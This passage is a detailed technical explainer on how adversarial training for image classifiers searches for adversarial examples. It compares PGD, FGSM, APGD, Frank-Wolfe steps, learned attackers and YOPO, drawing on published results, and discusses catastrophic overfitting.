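# How adversarial training searches for its adversarial examples: the inner maximisation step

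## The problem the inner loop has to solve

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. The model trains on images that an algorithm has first altered, within tight limits, so that the current model does badly on them. An adversarial example is an altered input that a model gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which is about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record and too small for people to see, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled the panda a gibbon.

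Somebody has to find these alterations, and the model changes all the time during training, so yesterday's alterations soon stop working. Each training step therefore contains a small search of its own. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one objective, and most later work has kept it:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

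Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and E is the average over the data. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse (usually the cross-entropy). The perturbation δ must come from S, the set of allowed changes. The max is the inner maximisation, which looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest while the weights are held fixed. The min is the outer minimisation, which is ordinary training on the examples the inner search returns.

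One training step takes a batch of images, runs the search on each, replaces every x with its x + δ, and then updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at the altered images. The update treats δ as a constant, even though δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and δ is a true maximiser, because the gradient at that δ is then a valid descent direction for the whole min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for a typical neural network with an approximate search, and rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss goes down during training.

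Adversarial training takes so much computation because the max is inside the average. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that every example poses a separate maximisation problem, so one cannot keep a single δ and update it alongside the weights. A search of ten gradient steps adds ten forward and backward passes to the one that training already needs. Most of the design questions about the inner loop concern how much of that extra computation improves robustness.

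### Perturbation sets and projection

Most papers use one of two perturbation sets, each with a radius ε. The ℓ∞ set is a box containing every δ whose coordinates are all at most ε in absolute value, so each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ₂ set is a ball containing every δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. For images, x + δ must also stay within the valid pixel range, usually 0 to 1.

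The same ε allows perturbations of much greater Euclidean length in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ₂ norm. A corner of the ℓ∞ box lies at Euclidean distance ε√d from the centre, where d is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, d is 3,072, so the corner is about 55 times as far from the centre as the edge of the ℓ₂ ball. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and experimenters choose ℓ₂ radii on a separate scale.

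A search that moves in steps will eventually leave the allowed set. Projection moves it back to the nearest allowed point, and the formula is simple for both norms. In ℓ∞, projection clips each coordinate of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. In ℓ₂, it shrinks the whole vector to length ε if it is too long. For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = (0.15, −0.05, 0.02), clipping changes only the first coordinate and gives (0.1, −0.05, 0.02), while shrinking gives roughly (0.094, −0.031, 0.013).

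The projection has to measure the perturbation from the clean input every time, which is easy to get wrong. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that an earlier version of their attack measured each stage's bound from the previous stage's output, so the perturbation could reach k × 8/255 after k stages.

### A case with an exact answer

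For a linear classifier nobody needs to search. Let the score be w·x + b, let y be +1 or −1, and define the margin as y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so it goes up whenever the margin goes down. Adding δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), a sum with one term y·wᵢ·δᵢ per coordinate. In the ℓ∞ box each δᵢ is free to take any value between −ε and ε whatever the others do, so one can minimise each term separately. The minimum is at δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), where the term equals −ε|wᵢ|. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) sets out the same derivation. Summing over coordinates, the worst perturbation is

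δ* = −ε · y · sign(w), and it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

For example, let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The clean margin is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.60 and the loss is 0.437. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which moves x to (0.2, 0.3, 0.3). It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, to 0.25, and raises the loss to 0.576.

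With an ℓ₂ ball of the same radius, the attacker's best perturbation is δ = −ε·y·w/‖w‖₂, which pushes straight against w. The length of w is about 2.29, so the margin falls only to 0.371 and the loss reaches 0.525. In general, the margin drops by ε times the dual norm of the weights (the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ₁, and ℓ₂ is its own dual). *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) states this rule for any norm and any convex, lower-semicontinuous loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the distance from a point to a linear decision boundary as the margin divided by the same dual norm. Here that distance is 0.171 in ℓ∞ and 0.262 in ℓ₂, so a radius of 0.1 reduces the margin without flipping the prediction.

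An ℓ∞ perturbation can lower a linear model's score much more in high dimensions. If the average absolute weight is m and there are n coordinates, the largest possible drop is εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of digit images. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

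Adversarial training of a linear model needs no inner loop, because the worst case has a formula. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) substitutes that formula into the loss and minimises ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). (Goodfellow and colleagues printed the formula with the label multiplying the penalty as well, which is correct only for y = +1.) The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like an ℓ₁ penalty on the weights, but it sits inside the loss, so unlike an ordinary weight penalty, its influence fades once the model classifies an example with a comfortable margin.

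### Why a deep network has no such formula

The linear case can be solved exactly because the loss depends on the input only through the score, and it either always rises or always falls as the score increases. In a deep network, the gradient with respect to the input changes from place to place inside the box, so a direction that raises the loss at x may lower it a short distance away. The loss is also not concave in the input, so a search can stop at a local maximum well below the highest loss in the box. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) nonetheless treats the network as linear near x and takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. This is exact for logistic regression, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that it stays exact whenever the gradient is constant throughout the box.

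Almost certainly, no algorithm can find the true maximum quickly in general. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that maximising the loss over a box is NP-hard for some networks with ReLU units (the standard unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that even deciding whether an ℓ∞ adversarial example exists for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. The second proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, with the network's inputs as the variables. Finding an input that flips the network's answer then amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies the formula, which is the textbook example of a hard problem.

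Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily avoid this difficulty. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest ℓ₁ perturbation that fools a network of n neurons to within a factor of about ln n. Marro and Lombardi prove that the outer problem, finding weights that make a network robust, is complete for a class one level above NP even for a single input. Most complexity theorists believe this class is strictly harder than NP. If they are right, training would stay hard even if every attack problem could be solved instantly.

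These worst-case results concern networks constructed for the proofs, and the problem may be easier on trained networks. There is some evidence that it is. Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristic attacks together on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks small enough for exact solvers to finish, and found that the pool overestimated the distance to the decision boundary by only 2% to 5% on average. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD, repeated gradient steps with a projection after each) from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. However, 100,000 runs of one method can all miss the same maxima, and they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. Marro and Lombardi's result covers only small networks, and their pool of attacks would take too much computation to run in a training step.

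So every practical inner loop is a heuristic, and its error has a known direction. Any δ in the perturbation set gives a loss no higher than the maximum, so what the search returns is a lower bound on the worst loss. The outer loop then pushes this lower bound down. It may do so by making the model robust, or by making the search fail, and the training loss looks the same in both cases. (Training on FGSM examples sometimes ends in exactly that second way, with a model that resists FGSM and almost nothing else.)

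### Measuring the result

Outside the training loop, robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The score depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model scores 98.8% on clean digits. At ε = 0.3, it scores 95.6% against FGSM and 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. A stronger attack might cause more misclassifications, so each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

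Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to make figures comparable, and it has become the standard test. It combines four attacks and requires no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed.

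An attack without gradients is included because of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes such a defence as one that "does not have useful gradients". Simply multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant can cause this. The classifier's decisions stay the same, but the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, which leaves a gradient attack with nothing to follow.

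AutoAttack reduces the risk of being fooled this way but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that averages over random, rescaled copies of the image and combines the predictions of several layers with an unusual voting rule. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack left it with 61.8% robust accuracy. They then made a copy of the defence with a plain average in place of the voting rule, attacked it using gradients averaged over the randomness, and tested the resulting images on the original. Robust accuracy fell to about 11%. That defence didn't use adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues identify defences based on adversarial training as the ones that have held up, so an AutoAttack figure for an adversarially trained model deserves more trust, though it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

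### What the clean input is doing there

Discussions of the inner loop often mention "including the clean input", and the phrase covers three separate things.

PGD can start its search at the clean input x or at x plus a random offset inside the perturbation set. Croce and Hein describe both practices.

The clean input x is also a candidate answer, because the set of allowed perturbations includes δ = 0. The self-tuning PGD in AutoAttack returns the highest-loss point it has visited, including its starting point, so if it starts at x, it can never return a point with a lower loss than x. Plain PGD returns its last point and FGSM returns the end of its single step, whatever the loss there. Either can therefore give the outer loop an "adversarial" example with a lower loss than the original, which some researchers call an abnormal adversarial example.

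The training loss can also include a term for the clean input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on αL(x) + (1 − α)L(x + δ) with α = 0.5, which weights the clean and adversarial losses equally. Mądry and colleagues' objective has no clean term. Including one changes the loss that the outer loop minimises but not the inner loop's search for δ.

The clean input x can be the starting point of the search, a term in the training loss, or a candidate for the maximum, and a method can use it in any combination of these ways. Goodfellow and colleagues start the search at x and give it half the weight in the training loss, but never consider it as a candidate. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point and don't use x in the loss or as a candidate. A claim that "adding the clean input" helps is hard to assess without knowing which of these uses the experimenter changed.

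### The choices that remain

*Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), presents the inner loop as a routine that requires choosing an initialisation, an attack, a loss, a step size and a number of steps.

1. How to turn a gradient into a step, and how many steps to take.
2. Whether a single step will do.
3. Where to start: at the clean input, at a random point, or at a perturbation left over from an earlier batch or epoch.
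4. How far to move along a chosen direction, either by a fixed rule or by testing the loss at several lengths.
5. Whether to go on outward until the predicted class changes.
6. Which loss to climb, and how close to its maximum the search needs to get.

Nearly all of the evidence on these choices comes from images, where a pixel's value can change by any small amount. Binary features and words change only in discrete jumps, so a method for them must first define what counts as a step.

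## Projected gradient steps

Projected gradient descent is the standard inner loop, and most alternatives change only one or two of its lines. The name is slightly confusing because the search increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues equivalently describe it as descent on the negative loss.

### One run of the loop

For an image x with label y, a step size α and a step count K, the search runs like this:

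1. Start. Set δ to zero, or draw each coordinate at random from the perturbation set.
2. Gradient. Run the network forward on x + δ to get the loss, then backward to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The weights stay fixed.
3. Step. For ℓ∞, add α·sign(g) to δ. For ℓ₂, add α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. Projection. Bring δ back into the perturbation set, then clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
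5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until K steps are done.
6. Return δ.

As formulas, and leaving out the pixel range, lines 3 and 4 are

ℓ∞: δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε)

ℓ₂: δ ← u·min(1, ε/‖u‖₂), where u = δ + α·g/‖g‖₂

Suppose ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and the perturbation of a mid-grey pixel starts at +5/255. If the gradient for that pixel is positive for two steps, the first step raises the perturbation to +7/255. The second would raise it to +9/255, but clipping reduces this to +8/255. If the gradient then becomes negative, the next step lowers the perturbation to +6/255. For a nearly black pixel with value 3/255, the perturbation can't go below −3/255, whatever ε allows, because pixel values can't be negative. Clipping to the pixel range never pushes δ out of the perturbation set, because the clean pixel is already in range and clipping only moves the altered pixel closer to it.

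Returning the best δ instead of the last requires only one more forward pass. The forward passes in line 2 give the loss at every point except the final one, so the search needs the extra pass to compare that point with the rest.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used ten steps by default in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, with α = 2/255 for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and α = 15/255 for an ℓ₂ radius of 128/255. Ten ℓ∞ steps can move a pixel by 20/255, more than the full width of the box (16/255), so a pixel can reach either edge from any start. The authors also note that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, complicates the search. Experimenters commonly let those averages change while the search runs, so each image's search depends a little on the other images in its batch.

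With K search steps, each training step takes K + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes, so Gowal and colleagues' standard run of 78,000 weight updates, with K = 10, takes about 858,000 pairs. Measured training time grows nearly in proportion to the number of pairs. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) report that 30 epochs took 15.3 minutes with two PGD steps, 28.3 with five and 49.8 with ten, or about 4.3 minutes for each additional step.

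Mądry and colleagues' default for CIFAR-10 was seven steps of 2/255 from a random start. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports that a model trained this way had an accuracy of 88.0% on clean images, 57.0% against FGSM, 51.2% against the seven-step attack used in training, 47.6% against 20 steps and 47.2% against 100 steps. The training attack overstated the model's robustness to the 100-step attack by four points, but the model kept most of its accuracy under this much longer search. That resistance to longer attacks is the main reason PGD training became the baseline for later work.

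### Why the step uses the sign

A small step s changes the loss by approximately g·s, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If each coordinate of s is at most α in absolute value, finding the best s is the same problem as attacking a linear classifier with weights g. The best step is s = α·sign(g), which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₁. This is the direction of steepest ascent under the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ₂ norm, the best step of length α is α·g/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₂.

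For example, let g = (4, −1, 0.1). The sign step is α(1, −1, 1) and raises the loss by 5.1α. A step along g, scaled so that its largest coordinate is also α, is α(1, −0.25, 0.025) and raises the loss by only about 4.25α, because it moves the second and third pixels by less than α.

Discarding the gradient's length also helps, because that length varies widely between images. Wang and Zhang computed the squared length of g for every CIFAR-10 test image on an adversarially trained model and found that it ranged from 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶ to 236. No single multiplier of the raw gradient could give a sensible step at both extremes. Using sign(g) instead moves each pixel by α unless its gradient is zero.

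However, this argument assumes that the loss is close to linear over the length of the step and that no pixel has reached the edge of the box yet. The sign step also moves a pixel whose gradient is almost zero as far as the pixel with the largest gradient.

### The case for raw gradients

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, asked whether the gradient magnitudes that sign(g) discards could make the attack stronger. They ran three seven-step ℓ∞ attacks on a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, tuning the step size separately for each. The first was ordinary PGD, and the second replaced sign(g) with g. The third was their own method, raw gradient descent (RGD), which also steps along g but accumulates the steps in an unclipped copy of the perturbation. The network receives only a clipped version of that copy.

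Suppose that ε is 8 and the raw steps for one pixel are +6, +6 and −5. If the search clips after each step, the pixel's perturbation goes to 6, then 8, then 3. In RGD, the hidden value goes to 6, 12 and 7, so the network receives 6, 8 and 7 after clipping. RGD ends 4 higher because its hidden value keeps the 4 units that the other search clips off after the second step.

The model kept 43.19% robust accuracy under PGD, 44.54% under naive raw steps and 42.88% under RGD (a lower figure means a stronger attack). Yang and colleagues attribute PGD's advantage over naive raw steps to the larger share of pixels it drives to the edge of the box (86.9%, against 59.1%). They support this with a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, in which the size of the change in δ limits how much the loss can rise at each step. A larger change therefore allows a larger rise but doesn't guarantee one. RGD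 also beat PGD with only 70.6% of pixels at the edge, so the share of pixels there can't fully explain an attack's strength.

RGD beats PGD by more when the radius is larger and the search is short. On another ResNet-18 at ε = 16/255, robust accuracy was 14.19% after seven steps of PGD and 13.37% after seven steps of RGD. The gap shrank as Yang and colleagues increased the number of steps to 20. When they replaced the first two steps of a 100-step attack with RGD steps, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points across 11 models.

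Their experiments also show how little the starting point matters to an attack on a finished model. Seven-step PGD left 43.27% from a zero start and 43.2% from a random start, a difference of about seven images in 10,000. (During training the start can also affect what the model learns, which this comparison doesn't measure.)

RGD's reported gains in training are far larger than its gains as an attack. With five search steps, switching from PGD to RGD raised a ResNet's robust accuracy from 29.32% to 44.67%, and with ten steps it raised a WideResNet's from 48.33% to 52.19%. These gains are doubtful because the only test was a ten-step PGD attack, which is too weak to rule out gradient masking. The PGD baselines also look poor, since Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a model with five PGD steps that reached 49.88% against a 50-step attack. RGD is slightly better than PGD as a short attack,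 but its value in training still needs to be tested with AutoAttack and stronger baselines.

### What more steps buy

Gowal and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with between 1 and 16 search steps (K) and tested each model with a strong set of attacks, including the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack. They set the step size to α = max(1.25ε/K, 0.007), so shorter searches use larger steps. The table gives their results and the total distance a pixel can travel in K steps, in multiples of ε.

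| Steps | Step size | Total travel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 1.25 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 1.25 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 1.25 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 1.8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 2.2 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 0.007 | 3.6 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

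Gowal and colleagues write that robust accuracy without extra images rises by 2.59 points from 4 to 8 steps, 0.75 from 8 to 10, and 0.51 from 10 to 16, but their results give 2.14 for the first gain (50.05 − 47.91). The last gain is not much larger than the noise. Ten repeats of the ten-step run had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the result for each other step count comes from the better of two runs. Still, more steps probably do help, because robust accuracy rises with each increase in steps, both with and without extra images.

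The step-size rule makes the cause harder to identify, because going from 4 steps to 8 gives the search more gradients but also lets each pixel travel further. Going from 2 steps to 4 keeps the total travel the same, and it gained only 0.16 points without extra images and 1.56 with them. Wang and Zhang's comparison suggests that travel matters a good deal. They trained one model with two steps of 8/255, which allow 2 radii of travel, and another with seven steps of 2/255, which allow 1.75. Against a 100-step attack, the two-step model scored 46.2% and the seven-step model 47.2%, though the two-step search needs fewer than half as many passes.

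Tsiligkaridis and Roberts kept the combined length of the steps at 2.5 times the radius ε, and the benefit of extra steps depended on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, training with 2, 5 and 10 steps gave accuracies of 44.12%, 45.46% and 45.38% against AutoAttack. At ε = 16/255, the accuracies were 16.49%, 22.27% and 22.62%. Going from two steps to five added 1.3 points at the smaller radius and 5.8 at the larger one, while going from five to ten made almost no difference at either. One would expect this if the loss is nearly linear across the small box and bends more across the large one.

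The number of steps mattered much more in *TAET* (2025), which trains on long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the images. Its accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 19.77% with five steps to 31.17% with ten, while clean accuracy fell from 78.86% to 74.25%. An epoch took 54 seconds with five steps, 85 with ten and 270 with forty, and the paper recommends ten as a compromise. The 11-point gain is much larger than any measured on balanced CIFAR-10, but it comes from one two-stage training method, so it mainly suggests that a step count chosen for one dataset may not suit another.

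A fixed number of steps may suit one model and fail another, partly because robust models take longer to attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which a 20-step PGD attack with radius 0.1 first fooled the model on each image. The attack fooled a model with ordinary training almost at once. Against a model trained at radius 0.1, it succeeded early on some images but took many steps on others. Against one trained at radius 0.2, it still had not succeeded on many images after all 20 steps. The experiment attacked models that had finished training, but it suggests that a short inner loop will miss more adversarial examples as a model becomes more robust during training.

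Increasing the training radius can improve robustness as much as adding steps, without extra computation. Gowal and colleagues trained at a radius of 9.6/255 but still tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, about twice the gain from raising the number of steps from 10 to 16, while clean accuracy fell from 84.85% to 83.60%. When they also trained on extra images, the gain was only 0.36 points. For TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a different loss, a radius of 9.6/255 helped slightly without the extra images but hurt with them.

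### Momentum and automatic step sizes

Long steps are useful early in the search but overshoot near the end, so a fixed α is a compromise. Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD in AutoAttack, tunes its own step size. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes its schedule as an exploration phase followed by an exploitation phase, with a first step of 2ε. Since 2ε is the full width of the ℓ∞ box, that step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge, wherever it started. Later, the algorithm shortens its steps when progress stalls.

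APGD also adds momentum. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) gives the update, which in terms of δ is

z = P(δₖ + η·s)

δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + 0.75(z − δₖ) + 0.25(δₖ − δₖ₋₁))

Here P is the projection, η is the current step size, and s is the sign or normalised gradient. The search makes three quarters of the move PGD would make and adds a quarter of its own previous move, which damps the zigzagging that long steps can cause. Each step still needs one forward and one backward pass.

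Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD at several step sizes. The fixed-step searches levelled off quickly, while APGD kept finding higher losses. On MNIST, PGD without momentum reached much lower losses than either PGD with momentum or APGD. They were attacking models that had already been trained, and they used many steps. Adversarial training usually uses about ten steps per search, which leaves APGD little time to adapt its step size.

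Some researchers train with APGD. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it as the inner attack and draws a norm at random for each batch. Each step follows the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞ and the normalised gradient for ℓ₂. For ℓ₁, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, each step changes only the coordinates with the largest gradients. The study is about the optimiser that updates the weights, so it is better evidence that APGD is practical in training than that APGD outperforms PGD there.

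### Frank-Wolfe steps

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an old method from convex optimisation, avoids projection altogether. At each step, it finds the point of the perturbation set that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way there. For ℓ∞ that point is the corner ε·sign(g), so the update is

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ·ε·sign(g)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the search goes on. The new δ is a weighted average of two points in the box, so it can't leave the box. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts start from δ = 0 with γ = 1, which makes the first step identical to FGSM.

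Using Frank-Wolfe steps instead of PGD saves very little time directly, because projection is trivial in ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ and K steps of either method need K forward and backward passes. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report similar robustness from the two. Frank-Wolfe does give them a measure of how much the gradient changes during the search, which takes little extra compute. This measure, which they call distortion, is the Euclidean length of δ divided by ε√d, the largest length possible in the ℓ∞ box. If the gradient's signs never change, every step moves toward the same corner and the distortion is 1. Each sign change moves a pixel back toward the centre of the box.

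After two steps, if a fraction p of the pixels changed sign and the second step used γ, the distortion is √(1 − 4pγ(1 − γ)). For example, with γ = 2/3, the pixels that kept their sign sit at ±ε and those that changed sit at ±ε/3. If 10% changed, the distortion is 0.95, and if 30% changed, it is 0.86. High distortion means the extra steps barely moved the perturbation from where FGSM put it, so the search can use fewer steps.

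An adaptive method adjusts the number of gradient steps during training. On the first few batches of each epoch, it runs two steps and measures the average distortion. If the distortion is above a threshold, it halves the step count for the rest of the epoch; otherwise, it adds two steps. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.900 gave 45.09% accuracy against AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training, compared with 45.38% after 49.8 minutes for ten-step PGD.

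Two-step PGD is the more demanding comparison. It reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes, so at this radius the adaptive rule gains about one point but takes 10% longer. The gain is larger at ε = 16/255, where the adaptive method reached 29.57% against a 50-step attack, compared with 24.76% for two-step PGD and 31.29% for ten-step PGD. However, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 thresholds and reported selected ones, and anyone using the method on a new dataset would also have to search for a threshold. A sudden drop in distortion also accompanies catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that threatens single-step training. The drop appeared with the two-step attack even though that attack fooled the collapsing model only 16% of the time.

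### A learned attacker

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, let a small trained model choose each step. For every image and every step, it takes the current gradient as input and scores seven operations: the sign step, the raw gradient step, a version of each with momentum, two kinds of random noise, and doing nothing. It samples one operation according to the scores and blends five candidate step sizes into one. After each batch, the attacker's own weights move in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, so the attacker and the classifier train together. (Xu and colleagues call A2 the first adversarial training method to focus on automating the search, although *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) had pursued a similar idea.)

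As an attack, A2 is only slightly stronger than PGD. Across four robust CIFAR-10 models, ten steps of A2 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more than ten steps of PGD with the same maximum step size. Generating the ten-step attack took 157.61 seconds with A2 and 147.09 seconds with PGD. The times are close because both methods spend nearly all of their time on passes through the classifier.

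A2's gains in training are larger than its gains in attack strength. On a WideResNet, replacing PGD with A2 raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 47.04% to 48.36% for ordinary adversarial training and from 53.08% to 55.03% for TRADES. Two other training methods gained 1.28 and 0.82 points. For ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 87.30% to 84.54%, so part of the robustness gain may come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. The other three methods improved both.

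A2's advantage also depends on the baseline. Gowal and colleagues got 50.80% accuracy under a similarly strong set of attacks, using plain ten-step PGD on a slightly shallower WideResNet and keeping the checkpoint with the best validation robustness. That beats Xu and colleagues' PGD baseline by more than A2 does. On a smaller network, A2 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against a 20-step attack by only 0.17 points at the best checkpoint, but it gained 3.4 points on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

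### Reusing the upper layers

YOPO, from *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), reduces the computation in each step, not the number of steps. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is the gradient with respect to the first layer's output, multiplied by the first layer's derivative. YOPO computes the first factor with a full forward and backward pass, then holds it fixed for several updates of δ, each of which needs only the first layer. *ROOM* (2022), a study of attacks under time limits, describes this as one full pass per group of updates.

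The name YOPO-3-5 refers to three full passes, each followed by five updates of δ that take little computation. PGD would need 15 full passes to make the same number of updates. YOPO also uses its full passes to collect the gradient for the weights. On CIFAR-10 with steps of 2/255, YOPO-3-5 trained in 299 minutes and reached 87.27% accuracy on clean images and 43.04% against 20-step PGD. *You Only Propagate Once* describes this as a slight drop in robustness in exchange for the larger speed-up, and reports that YOPO generally performs comparably to PGD training.

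The updates that reuse the fixed factor are less informative than the same number of full gradient steps, because the factor becomes outdated as δ changes. If the first layer is a plain convolution, its derivative doesn't depend on the input, so all five updates in a group point the same way. With sign steps, YOPO-3-5 would then be equivalent to three PGD steps of 10/255. Wang and Zhang's two long steps did nearly as well as seven short ones, so ordinary PGD may achieve much of YOPO's reduction in computation by taking fewer, longer steps.

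## Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

With FGSM as the inner loop, a training update needs two forward and backward passes, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. But partway through training, the model can lose its robustness to multi-step attacks within an epoch while remaining robust to FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call this catastrophic overfitting, a term they take from Wong, Rice and Kolter.

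### The problem that FGSM solves exactly

FGSM's step gives the exact maximum, over the ℓ∞ box, of a linear approximation to the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g is the gradient at the clean input x. The step also maximises the real loss if g is constant throughout the box. In fact it is enough for g to keep its direction, because the loss then depends on the input only through g·x. Logistic regression is an example, since its gradient changes in length from place to place but never turns.

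For a smooth loss, the main error in the approximation is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This error tends to grow with the square of the perturbation's length, and FGSM goes straight to a corner of the box, which is as far from x as the search is allowed to go. It therefore relies on the linear approximation where that approximation is worst. (ReLU networks aren't smooth, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that longer perturbations bring larger errors there too.)

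If the input is a single pixel with ε = 0.1 and the loss is 0.5 + 4δ − 30δ², the gradient at the clean input is 4, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.9 there, but the actual loss is 0.6, which is close to the maximum of 0.633. If the curvature doubles, so that the loss is 0.5 + 4δ − 60δ², FGSM makes the same move, but the loss at δ = 0.1 is only 0.3. This is below the clean loss of 0.5, whereas a step a third as long would have reached 0.567.

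### Early signs of trouble

The first reports came from experiments on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that their adversarially trained models did better on adversarial images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label that a model can learn to exploit.

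An attack can avoid using the true label by stepping towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never used the true labels. It suggests the simpler explanation that, at some small radii, a step along the gradient slightly lowers the loss, as in the second one-pixel case above.

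Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that the models' gradients had become misleading. They argued that single-step training has a "degenerate" solution, in which the loss surface curves so sharply near the data that one step misses the high losses nearby. To look for it, they compared the single-step least-likely-class attack with a multi-step attack on 1,000 test images, using an Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against the single-step attack. The single step reached 19% of the best loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. They describe the first result as getting within 19% of the best loss, but they treat the fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be shares of the best loss. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to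 0.02. A flat loss surface can't explain this, because the adversarially trained model had longer gradients (0.17 on average, against 0.10).

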